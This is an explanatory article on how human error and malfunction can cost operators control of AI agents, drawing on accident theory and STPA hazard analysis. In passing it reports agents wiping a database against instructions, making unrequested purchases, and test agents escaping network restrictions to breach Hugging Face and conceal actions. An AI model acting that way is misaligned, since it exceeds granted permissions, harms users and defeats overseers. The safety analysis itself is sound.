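# How Human Error and Malfunction Can Cost People Control of AI Systems

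## What losing control by accident means

Loss of control of an AI system is a state in which the people responsible for it cannot prevent, limit or reverse what it does. It can be brief and local, or lasting and widespread. Much of the writing on the subject concerns very capable future systems that resist the people who built them. People can also lose control by accident, with no attacker involved and even if the system has no aims of its own. For example, someone may type a command into the wrong window, a monitoring screen may freeze on a healthy reading, or a stop button that once worked may fail.

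Such accidents matter more now that companies and private users run AI agents, which complete tasks by taking a series of actions through tools, such as running code or sending email. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands a request may send an email before the user notices the mistake. An agent's operators are the people who configure, deploy, supervise or use it. They can lose control of it through operator error, which is an unintended wrong action, omission or judgement of their own, or through malfunction, which occurs when hardware, software or a model departs from its intended function.

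### Three definitions compared

Researchers and official bodies disagree on how broadly to define loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) describe a hypothetical state in which an AI system diverges so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that people have lost control when they cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition applies whether or not the system has diverged from its authorised constraints.

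The narrowest wording comes from the International AI Safety Report, a yearly expert review. Its 2025 edition, as quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), limited the term to AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the same basic idea of AI systems operating outside human control.

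An invented case shows how much these definitions differ. An office manager wants to give an agent read-only access to a shared mailbox but ticks the box for full access by mistake, then asks the agent to tidy up. It deletes two thousand messages, which have no backup, before she closes the program. Under the UN panel's wording, this arguably counts as loss of control, because for some minutes she could not reliably direct the agent. Under the 2025 wording of the International AI Safety Report, it does not, because she had an easy path to regaining control and took it. The think tank's definition gives an odd result, because she cannot revert the outcome, yet the agent stayed within its authorised constraints, since she had authorised deletion without noticing.

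That oddity matters particularly for accidents, because a definition that requires the system to breach its constraints will miss any case in which the constraints themselves were wrong, such as when someone granted a permission by mistake. Similarly, the seven warning signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose all concern the AI system's behaviour. They include scheming, deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition, but not a broken alarm or a careless approval. The report also cites a distinction from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that leaves more room for human failures. In "active" loss of control, the AI system undermines human control, on purpose or not, while in "passive" loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. For accidents, it seems best to keep the think tank's three verbs, which include reversal, and to follow the UN panel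 in not specifying the cause.

### Degrees of loss of control

A wide definition has the drawback of putting a deleted inbox and the end of civilisation under one name. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research therefore sort events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting the damage it has already set in motion. They compare the interruption to catching a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not restore those that have already fallen.

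They distinguish three degrees of severity. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main case. They count only Bounded and Strict events as loss of control proper. Their examples of Deviation include a coding agent that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought an item when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. The deleted mailbox is also a Deviation.

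Stix and colleagues separate Deviation from Bounded and Strict loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. This is the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, at which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event in 2011. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the dollar losses for 12 of them. All 12 were above the threshold, eight as Bounded and four as Strict. Their plot uses a logarithmic scale, in which an event's score is 100 × log(loss in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion), with $550 trillion standing for extinction. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62 and a $10,000 accident scores 27, so distances on the plot badly understate the differences in losses.

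Stix and colleagues infer from the empty space below the line that "loss of control" does not properly describe today's AI incidents. The inference looks weak. Scenario writers tend to choose disasters, and the 12 cases with cost estimates reflect what has worried researchers more than what the term can cover. The plot also uses one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, as the team acknowledges, so it cannot show cases where the two differ. In accidents they often could. An agent might wipe a clinic's records in four seconds and then stop, or a pricing agent might overcharge every customer by a penny for a year because nobody can find where it runs. Stix and colleagues list such mismatched cases for further research, and they allow that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

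Degrees of loss of control are still useful, provided writers state the degree when they use the term. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A firm may lose control of one agent for an afternoon while keeping control of its business.

### The five parts of control

Most definitions of losing control don't say what control is. Chin and colleagues try to define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reach them reliably. In their account, reaching a goal takes a loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do next, and intervening, repeated until the goal is met. Each function can fail in its own ways. Sensing can lag behind events or lack detail, decisions can stall or follow a rigid rule, and an intervention can come at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

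For an AI system under human supervision, this means control has four parts: a correct instruction that people can change, accurate information about what the system is doing, sound human judgement about that information, and a working way to intervene. A fifth part is containment, which limits what the system can reach through measures such as permissions, network barriers and isolated test environments. Stix and colleagues devote much of their practical advice to containment, and recommend the old security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires.

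Every one of the five can fail through a person or through a machine, as in these invented cases:

| Part of control | Operator error | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | A manager tells an agent to delete all "test" accounts, forgetting that one customer is called Test Valley Farms. | A web form cuts off long instructions, and the agent never receives the final words "but do not send it". |
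| True picture | An engineer silences an agent's warnings during a noisy afternoon and forgets to turn them back on. | The logging disk fills up, and the dashboard goes on displaying the last good hour. |
| Sound judgement | At the end of a night shift a supervisor approves the fortieth request without reading it. | A faulty detector raises hundreds of false alarms an hour, and the supervisor takes the real one for another. |
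| Means of intervention | A technician stops the wrong one of two agents with nearly identical names. | The stop command ends the main program, but a bug leaves the copies it started running. |
| Containment | A tester pastes the password for the live system into a trial set-up. | A software update resets a firewall and opens an isolated machine to the internet. |

People can lose one part of control without losing control altogether. If an agent has the wrong instruction but a supervisor notices and can stop it, the error wastes a few minutes. Containment is special because it works even if nobody notices the problem in time. An agent without the password to the live database cannot delete it, whatever its instructions and however inattentive its supervisor. The parts also depend on one another. Excellent judgement is little help to a supervisor whose dashboard froze an hour ago, because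 the situation it shows is over.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The middle column of the table groups together different kinds of failure. In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason set out the standard way of separating them, based on what the person meant to do. Safety engineers in aviation, medicine and nuclear power still use it.

A slip is an error in carrying out a sound plan, as when an engineer means to select the test database but clicks on the live one. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when she switches off a network barrier for maintenance and forgets to switch it back on. A mistake, in Reason's sense, is an error in the plan itself. The engineer does what she intended, but she has wrongly assumed that the agent cannot send email because she never installed a mail program, when it can reach one through a web browser. Slips and lapses sometimes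 come to light quickly because the result differs from what the person expected, while mistakes tend to go unnoticed for longer because everything seems to be going to plan.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice, usually without any wish to do harm. The engineer knows that a colleague should review new permissions, but she skips the review because it is Friday and the colleague has left. This is not an operator error in the strict sense, because she meant to do it, but it removes the check that would have caught such an error. If she had skipped the review to cause damage, Reason would call it sabotage, and it would not be an accident.

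These distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. A clearer screen can prevent a slip and a checklist can prevent a lapse, but neither helps much when an engineer is wrong about what her agent can access. Telling people to be more careful is a poor way to prevent violations that a tight deadline makes almost unavoidable.

Reason also distinguished active errors from latent ones by when their effects appear. An active error has its effect almost at once, and the person at the controls usually makes it. A latent fault does no visible harm until other conditions occur, and it often begins with people far from the event, such as designers, managers or maintenance staff. Malfunctions can also be latent. Suppose a change in March disables the stop command for an agent, and nobody needs to stop the agent until October. For seven months the organisation has no way to intervene and no reason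 to suspect this. If a supervisor then types one wrong instruction, an investigator who looks only at October will blame the supervisor. Emergency controls are prone to latent faults because people seldom use them. Such faults are central to normal accident theory, which holds that in certain complex systems small faults will sooner or later combine into large failures.

### What "normally robust" means

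Control is normally robust when it works under the conditions for which people designed and tested it. Chin and colleagues do not set a universal standard of reliability, which they say depends on the circumstances and on who sets the goal. Engineers might promise only that a machine will stay within its operating limits 95% of the time, and a driver might promise to arrive barring extraordinary events.

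Chin and colleagues also borrow the idea of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. A system needs enough capacity to deal with the disturbances its surroundings produce, and capacity here includes speed and reach as well as force. Suppose a supervisor can read 20 approval requests an hour with proper attention, and the company tested its agent at ten requests an hour. The arrangement is robust. Then a colleague starts five copies of the agent to meet a deadline, and 50 requests an hour arrive. Every component still works as it did when tested, but the supervisor can no longer read all the requests with proper attention.

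A record of safe operation is therefore evidence about the conditions under which it was collected, and weaker evidence about other conditions. Stix and colleagues note that an AI system's capabilities, permissions and place of use are all likely to change while it is in service, and that its risks change with them. Ordinary machinery may run under the same conditions for years, but a new model version or one extra permission can take an AI agent outside the range that anyone has tested, with no visible change on the dashboard.

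### Accident, attack and misalignment

In an attack, unlike an accident, somebody intends the harmful result, or at least the intrusion that leads to it. The same weakness can lead to either. If a technician leaves a database open to the internet, a thief can find it, and so can an AI agent looking for information to finish its task. Securing the database helps against both, but deterring or catching criminals does nothing about the agent.

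Misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims or methods that its developers or users did not intend, is harder to classify. Stix and colleagues treat it as one kind of malfunction and distinguish it from "pure malfunction", a system error or software failure with no misaligned aim behind it. They give the example of a string of letters so rare that early OpenAI language models, when asked what it meant, explained the word "distribute" instead. They argue that pure malfunctions would still sometimes occur even if researchers solved alignment, because nobody can prove in advance that they will not. They name misalignment and pure malfunction as the two triggers for loss of control, and place human misjudgement earlier, among the reasons people give a system dangerous access. This division seems too neat, because an operator's mistake can also trigger loss of control.

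Misalignment and plain error both lead to unwanted actions, but the UN panel's thematic brief on loss of control, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, gives a reason to distinguish them. Developers can often reduce random mistakes by making a system more competent or correcting a specific fault. When a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, greater competence may make matters worse, because the system gets better at pursuing that goal.

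Human error and malfunction can occur together. The Hindustan Times describes four cybersecurity tests in which models had a live internet connection by mistake. The AI developer Anthropic disclosed the tests between July and September 2026. In one, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off. In another, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. The error was of the same general kind in both cases, but the outcome depended a good deal on how the model behaved.

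The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, shows the combination on a larger scale. AI agents in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got past network restrictions and compromised parts of both companies' systems. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps, so the intrusion was not an attack in the usual sense. OpenAI called the actions unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, the Hindustan Times reported. The panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, named three conditions for losing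 control of an AI system. Its goal must be misaligned, it must be capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings must leave it free to do so. Operator error and malfunction most often create the third condition. Better-maintained barriers could have stopped these agents without changing their goals.

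## What accident theory says about well-guarded systems

Better barriers might have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But operators of nuclear plants, airliners and missile forces were adding alarms, approvals and backups for decades before AI agents existed, and they still sometimes lost control. Accident researchers disagree about why. One camp holds that extra safeguards can cause accidents, another that well-run organisations prevent nearly all accidents, and a third that both camps confuse safety with reliability.

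### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow began studying accidents in well-guarded systems after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to shut, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Because the water-level reading was also misleading, they cut back the emergency cooling. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), Perrow argued that the separate failures in such an accident are often trivial and have backups, and that the harm comes from the way they interact.

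Perrow blamed two properties of the system as a whole, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned, or that people planned and then forgot. For some critical period, the operators cannot see or understand what is happening. In a linear process, steps follow one another in an expected order and a fault is easy to see. If a crane is about to drop its load on a boiler, the driver knows at once what will happen next. Complexity in this sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Perrow counted universities as complex and the manufacture of F-16 fighter planes as linear.

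Tight coupling means there is little slack between steps. Processes run fast and cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and any buffer or substitute has to be in place beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise. A university that loses a batch of exam papers can take a week to sort it out, but a runaway chemical reaction leaves no time for that.

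One of Perrow's cases is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The wreck happened to gash the hull where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the warm pump room, thinned, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it turned to gas and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. A trained fire crew later opened a door, heard a series of explosions, concluded that the oil was still producing explosive gas, and gave up on that part of the ship. The explosions were actually three nearly empty gas bottles bursting in the heat. Storing the bottles there had been sensible, and a rule against it would hardly have helped, since nobody could know where the next fire would start.

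Perrow argues that better engineering does not remove such accidents, partly because designers can guard only against the interactions they think of. Safeguards also add parts that can themselves interact. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that backup components were the main defence against failure and also a main source of it. According to Princeton University Press' summary of *Normal Accidents*, the test of a new safety system helped produce the Chernobyl meltdown. Perrow also saw a dilemma in how to organise the operators. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires them to obey a central plan immediately. He doubted that one organisation could manage both.

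Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system. He said explicitly that the term was "not a statement of frequency", and they may be very rare. He also thought that some dangerous systems could be made safer. He believed that better organisation and technology had done this for air traffic control by reducing both its complexity and its coupling. But he wrote in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are too dangerous to exist.

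One difficulty is that complexity and coupling are hard to measure in advance. After an explosion, an investigator can nearly always find an interaction that nobody foresaw, so there is a risk of calling a system complex just because it had an accident.

### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's comparison

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked why some hazardous organisations have so few accidents. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and an electricity company with a nuclear plant. They found leaders who put safety ahead of output, overlapping checks, constant training and a habit of learning from small errors. They also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma on the carriers, which have a strict hierarchy in routine work but pass authority to whoever knows most about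 the problem when things speed up. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt landings if he sees a danger.

According to such findings, operators play a much more active part in safety. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short essay that safety engineers often cite, Cook (1998) likewise writes that people continually create failure-free operation by keeping a system within tolerable limits. On this view, counting only operators' errors misses the many occasions when the same operators prevented an accident.

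The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long list of near misses in the records, even though decades had passed with thousands of warheads on alert and no accidental nuclear war. The near misses weakened the history's apparent support for the Berkeley group, and some of them began with a safeguard.

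During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighter planes to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

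The miswired alarm was a latent fault, in Reason's sense, in a device whose only purpose was protection. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He also found that the armed forces had learned less from their near misses than the Berkeley account would suggest, because units had reasons to play down embarrassing events. La Porte protested that his group had observed a few unusual organisations and had never proposed the general theory of safety that Sagan drew from those observations.

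Either side can cite the same event. A follower of Perrow will point to the alarm, and a follower of La Porte will point to the officer in the car. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, offers a third explanation for the absence of catastrophe: the engineers of nuclear command systems used conservative techniques and kept unnecessary software out of critical functions. We cannot tell from a single outcome, war or no war, which of these contributed most.

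Perrow was less pessimistic than summaries of the debate sometimes suggest. His remarks on air traffic control show that he allowed for exceptions, but AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on the patient-safety website of a US health agency, describes him as claiming that complexity and tight coupling make a major accident more probable over time whatever people do to increase safety.

The Berkeley lessons may not carry over well to AI agents, because the models change, which leaves operators less chance than a carrier crew has to learn how their equipment fails.

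### The ironies of automation

Both theories assume that operators can step in when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes intervening harder. Designers automate a task because they regard people as slow and unreliable, but they automate only the parts they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then handle the rare, hard cases and watch the machine the rest of the time.

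Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An operator who controls a chemical plant by hand every day knows how it responds and makes small, early corrections. After some years of watching a computer do it, she is closer to a beginner, and she has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Because she has not been controlling the plant, she also has to work out under pressure what has just happened and what is likely to come next.

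Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator may not notice until the fault is more than the controller can correct. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person could, nobody can check those decisions properly in real time, and the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

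The crash of Air France 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, fits this pattern. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* recounts that a minor sensor fault made the autopilot switch off, and that a junior pilot, suddenly in manual control, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the best automated systems may require the most operator training, because an operator who has to intervene once in five years gets no practice on the job. She suggested training operators on simulators and letting them control the process by hand for a short time each shift.

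Bainbridge's argument applies quite directly to AI agents. A programmer who used to write database changes might now approve an agent's instead. For months the changes are fine. When a dangerous one arrives, she has written little database code for a year, hasn't been following the agent's reasoning, and has forty more requests waiting. Automation bias makes this worse. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system despite contradictory information, and warn that it erodes a user's ability to control an AI system. Bainbridge's paper rests on reasoning and on studies of industrial operators, so experiments are still needed to measure how large the effect is for AI agents.

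### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that an accident can happen even when every part of a system does what its specification requires. She rejects the assumption, which underlies most accident investigation, that accidents result from a chain of failures in which one broken part or wrong action leads to the next. Investigators have traditionally looked for such a chain and tried to prevent a repetition by making one of those parts or actions more reliable.

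A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs shook as they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected, and the software interpreted the resulting signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs had not broken and the software had followed its instructions, but nobody had told the programmers to make it ignore that signal.

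Leveson's *Safety III* (2020), like her earlier work, treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how a system's parts interact. People keep a system safe by enforcing limits on its behaviour, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), represents an organisation as a hierarchy of controllers, in which managers control engineers, engineers control software and software controls machinery. Each controller sends commands down, receives feedback, and acts on a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. At Three Mile Island, the operators' process model was wrong because they believed that an open valve was closed.

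In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson and three colleagues agreed with Perrow that backups have limits and can add complexity. But they argued that his pessimism is justified only if backups are the main way to make a system safe. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, or install an interlock that makes a dangerous sequence impossible.

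They also accused both camps of confusing safety with reliability. A reliable part does what its designers specified, which may be dangerous. An agent that carries out every deletion without error is reliable but hazardous if somebody gave it the wrong list. If the agent crashes before it reaches the database, it is unreliable but, on that occasion, safe.

This criticism seems right but incomplete, and it makes Perrow's theory more useful. If designers choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is, they can often make it less so. But Leveson cannot promise that analysts will find every dangerous interaction beforehand, so Perrow's doubt on that point stands.

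### Maas and Danzig on AI

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He argues that many AI systems have both of Perrow's properties, perhaps more so than nuclear plants. They are complex because people cannot fully inspect or predict what a trained network will do, and because a bad output may come from a faulty sensor, skewed training data, an attack or something else. They are tightly coupled when they act at high speed in networks, as trading programs do, so a person watching may be unable to stop an error in time.

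Maas repeats Perrow's warning that safeguards such as tripwires, fail-safes and software that monitors its own performance add parts that can fail unnoticed, and that they may encourage users to take more risks. He adds that people may not know what a near miss looks like in an opaque system, so they get fewer warnings to learn from. Sagan's generals did not have this problem to the same extent.

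Maas notes exceptions to his rule. If an algorithm recommends a prison sentence, courts and officials still take days or weeks to act on it, so a human check can work reasonably well even though the algorithm may be biased. The same model can therefore be loosely coupled in one job and tightly coupled in another. For example, a person has time to catch a mistake if an agent only drafts her emails, but not if it also sends them. Maas proposes remedies that include less coupling, less opacity, limits on speed and autonomy outside the intended setting, and a variety of AI designs, so that one flaw does not bring down every system at once. He calls these proposals largely speculative, and he argues by analogy, without measuring the coupling of any actual system.

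Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, reached similar conclusions about armed forces. *Technology Roulette* (2018), his report for the Center for a New American Security, predicts that the American security establishment will lose control of what it creates on a number of occasions. He points out that deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, and that rivals copy new technologies, often with weaker safety standards. He argues that keeping "humans in the loop" brings "little and declining benefit". Part of the reasoning, according to Breaking Defense, is that a commander who learns about the battlefield only from the machine's own screens can hardly provide an independent check on the machine.

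Danzig's conclusion about human approval is too sweeping for ordinary AI agents, given Maas's point about slow decisions. Someone with an hour and a separate source of information can catch many errors. Danzig's advice to address such problems before people depend on a technology is stronger. His report cites the insecurity of digital networks as proof that correcting them afterward is very hard and perhaps impossible.

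### Hazard analysis for AI systems

Leveson's approach has led to more detailed work on AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons from it for preventing harm from AI systems. Researchers have since used her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is meant to find inadequate control before an accident happens.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes in each part of a control loop: the controller, its process model, the process it controls, the sensors and the means of acting. They stress that hazards can arise even when each AI operates exactly as its developers trained it to. They covered only a simple control system already in operation, and left out multi-agent and self-modifying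 systems.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a more specific case, an AI coding agent working inside the company that develops it. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents, so their results do not describe any particular developer. They listed six losses and eight hazards, and three of the hazards also apply to a much simpler system that conveniently illustrates how STPA works.

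Suppose a mail-order company gives an agent write access to its customer database so it can merge 50,000 duplicate records, and an engineer supervises the agent. The example is invented, but the analysis follows the steps of STPA.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The analysts begin with outcomes that the company would find unacceptable. Here these are the permanent loss of customer records and the loss of human control over the database. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if circumstances were unfavourable. A hazard is something the company can control, unlike bad luck. Three from Carlucci and colleagues apply:

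- The agent has more permissions than its task requires. It needs to edit and merge records, but its account can delete entire tables.
- The agent acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene.
- Other systems depend on the database in ways that prevent a safe return to an earlier state. The shop writes new orders to it all day, so restoring last night's copy would erase today's orders.

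The analysts reverse each hazard to get a rule, called a constraint. Carlucci and colleagues write three constraints for every hazard: one to prevent it, one to detect it and return to safety, and one to recover after a loss. For excess permissions, the company must limit the account to the permissions the task needs, detect and withdraw any extra ones before the agent uses them, and be able to undo whatever the agent did with them.

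The speed hazard allows some simple arithmetic. The number of wrong deletions that the agent can make before it stops is roughly its speed multiplied by the total delay:

*wrong deletions = deletions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide and act)*

If the agent deletes 20 records a second, or 1,200 a minute, and the engineer needs ten minutes to notice the mistake and five to stop it, the agent can wrongly delete 18,000 records. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's reported delay of about 30 minutes before human review of its coding agents. With that delay, the total would be 36,000. Slowing the agent to six deletions a minute would limit the damage to 90 records in 15 minutes, but the whole job would then take nearly six days instead of 42 minutes. The company could instead loosen what Perrow calls the coupling by holding each deletion in a queue for an hour before it takes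 effect. The agent would work as fast as before, and the engineer would have time to cancel.

**Step 2: the control loop.** Next the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The engineer controls the agent, and the agent controls the database. The engineer can give instructions, change permissions and stop the agent. She receives feedback from a log, an alert and the agent's summary of its work. The analysts also write down each controller's process model. The engineer believes that the agent can only edit records, because she asked the IT department to set it up that way. The agent treats two records with the same name and postcode as belonging to one customer, which is wrong for a father and son who share a name and live together.

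The drawing can reveal a weakness before anyone discusses a failure. In this company, most of what the engineer knows about the agent comes from the agent itself. Carlucci and colleagues describe a related problem in code review, where a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can make this mistake.

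**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** Most commands are unsafe only in particular contexts, and STPA distinguishes four ways this can happen. The analysts check every command in the drawing for all four, as shown here for two of them.

| How the action is unsafe | The engineer pauses the agent | The agent deletes a record |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | She lets the agent run while it is deleting live customers. | It keeps the record of a customer who has asked the company to erase her data. |
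| Somebody takes it when it does harm | She pauses a healthy agent after it has erased two old records and before it has saved the merged one. | It deletes the son because he shares his father's name and address. |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | She pauses it after 18,000 wrong deletions. | It deletes the originals before checking that the merged record has saved. |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | She lifts the pause before anyone has corrected the instruction. | It carries on past the end of the approved list. |

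A stop command can leave a database half changed if it interrupts a merge. This risk, listed in the second row, is easy to overlook because people tend to think of stop commands as harmless. In the safe design, the agent completes each merge entirely or not at all.

**Step 4: causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could come about, and how a correct action could fail to work. They go around the loop. Take the case in which the engineer pauses the agent too late:

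- She has accurate information but decides too slowly. The alert reaches her at once, but company rules require a manager's approval and the manager is in a meeting.
- Her information is late or wrong. The alert sits among hundreds of routine messages, or the dashboard shows figures from an hour ago.
- Her command goes astray. She pauses a different agent with a similar name. Or she withdraws the agent's permission, but it goes on working with a login token that the system issued earlier.
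- Her command arrives, but the harm continues. The agent pauses, while a script that it started goes on deleting.

Each scenario needs a different fix, and telling the engineer to pay more attention would address almost none of them. Several involve no broken part. The approval rule works as the company intended, and the login token stays valid for as long as its designers meant it to. An investigator looking for a chain of failures could easily miss these scenarios.

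Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 such scenarios for their coding agent. They checked the scenarios and had another instance of the model group them into 35 general types. The examples above follow several of those types.

### Safeguards that weaken together

STPA describes the controls as people designed them. Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to ask how well-designed controls might decay in ordinary use. This method examines normal variations in everyday work, such as vague instructions or hasty reviews, and how they combine.

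The most important pattern they describe is one they call correlated control drift. One set of policies determines what the agent may do, how people review its work and when alarms sound. Over months, staff make adjustments that each seem reasonable. They grant a few more exceptions, remove an alert that has never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as the amount of code grows. These changes all respond to the same pressure to get work done, and all reduce the margin of safety. The company appears to have four independent safeguards, but the same problem can now pass through all four.

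Perrow's worry about backups can be stated more precisely as a worry about common-cause failure, in which one shared fault makes several safeguards fail at once. Suppose a mail-order company protects its database with a permission limit, an alert and a human reviewer, and one tired administrator sets up all three from the same outdated document. A fourth safeguard based on that document would add little protection, so the company would do better to keep a copy of the database on a separate system under someone else's control.

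A model upgrade can cause the same problem in a day, because staff tuned the alarms to the old model's behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues also noticed that developers' published safety frameworks name an officer who can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict deployment afterwards. The companies may well have such a person, but if they don't, nobody is assigned to restrict a deployment.

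### Where control may fail, and how often

None of these theories yields a probability, and Perrow denied that his was about frequency. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he wrote in the 1999 edition that the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000, could be "the quintessential Normal Accident". Very little happened, and Collins, in his review *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, finds that analysis slightly overblown in hindsight. The outcome does not refute Perrow, because he had said only that such an accident could happen, and programmers had spent years correcting the fault. But since his theory is consistent with both disaster and calm, a company cannot use it to decide how much to spend on prevention.

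STPA has a similar limit. Carlucci and colleagues, who use it, refuse to rank their hazards by likelihood or severity because the necessary operational data are not public and any figures would seem more precise than they are. They also explain that the usual calculation, which assigns a probability to each step towards an accident and combines them, does not yet work here because there is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophic loss of control has ever occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. Incident counts can provide some numbers for smaller failures.

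The number of scenarios does not measure how likely a failure is. A system with thirty-five identified types of failure is not necessarily riskier than one with twelve, because a more patient analyst will find more, and different analysts would draw different loops from the same documents. Carlucci and colleagues add that the language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They have not confirmed that any of their hazards occurs in practice.

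A company can still test what the analysis turns up. The engineer at the mail-order firm can run the agent on a copy of the database, pause it, and see whether its scripts stop too. She can also withdraw a permission and time how long the old login keeps working. If it works for another eight hours, she has found a gap in her control, even if no one can estimate how often it would matter.

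## Investigated accidents in earlier automated systems

The mail-order company is invented, but official investigators have found similar gaps in real accidents. Stockbrokers, airlines and car developers relied on automation before AI agents came into use. When it went wrong, investigators could examine the logs, question staff and sometimes work out what difference one more safeguard would have made.

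### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician installed a software update on only seven of eight servers. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

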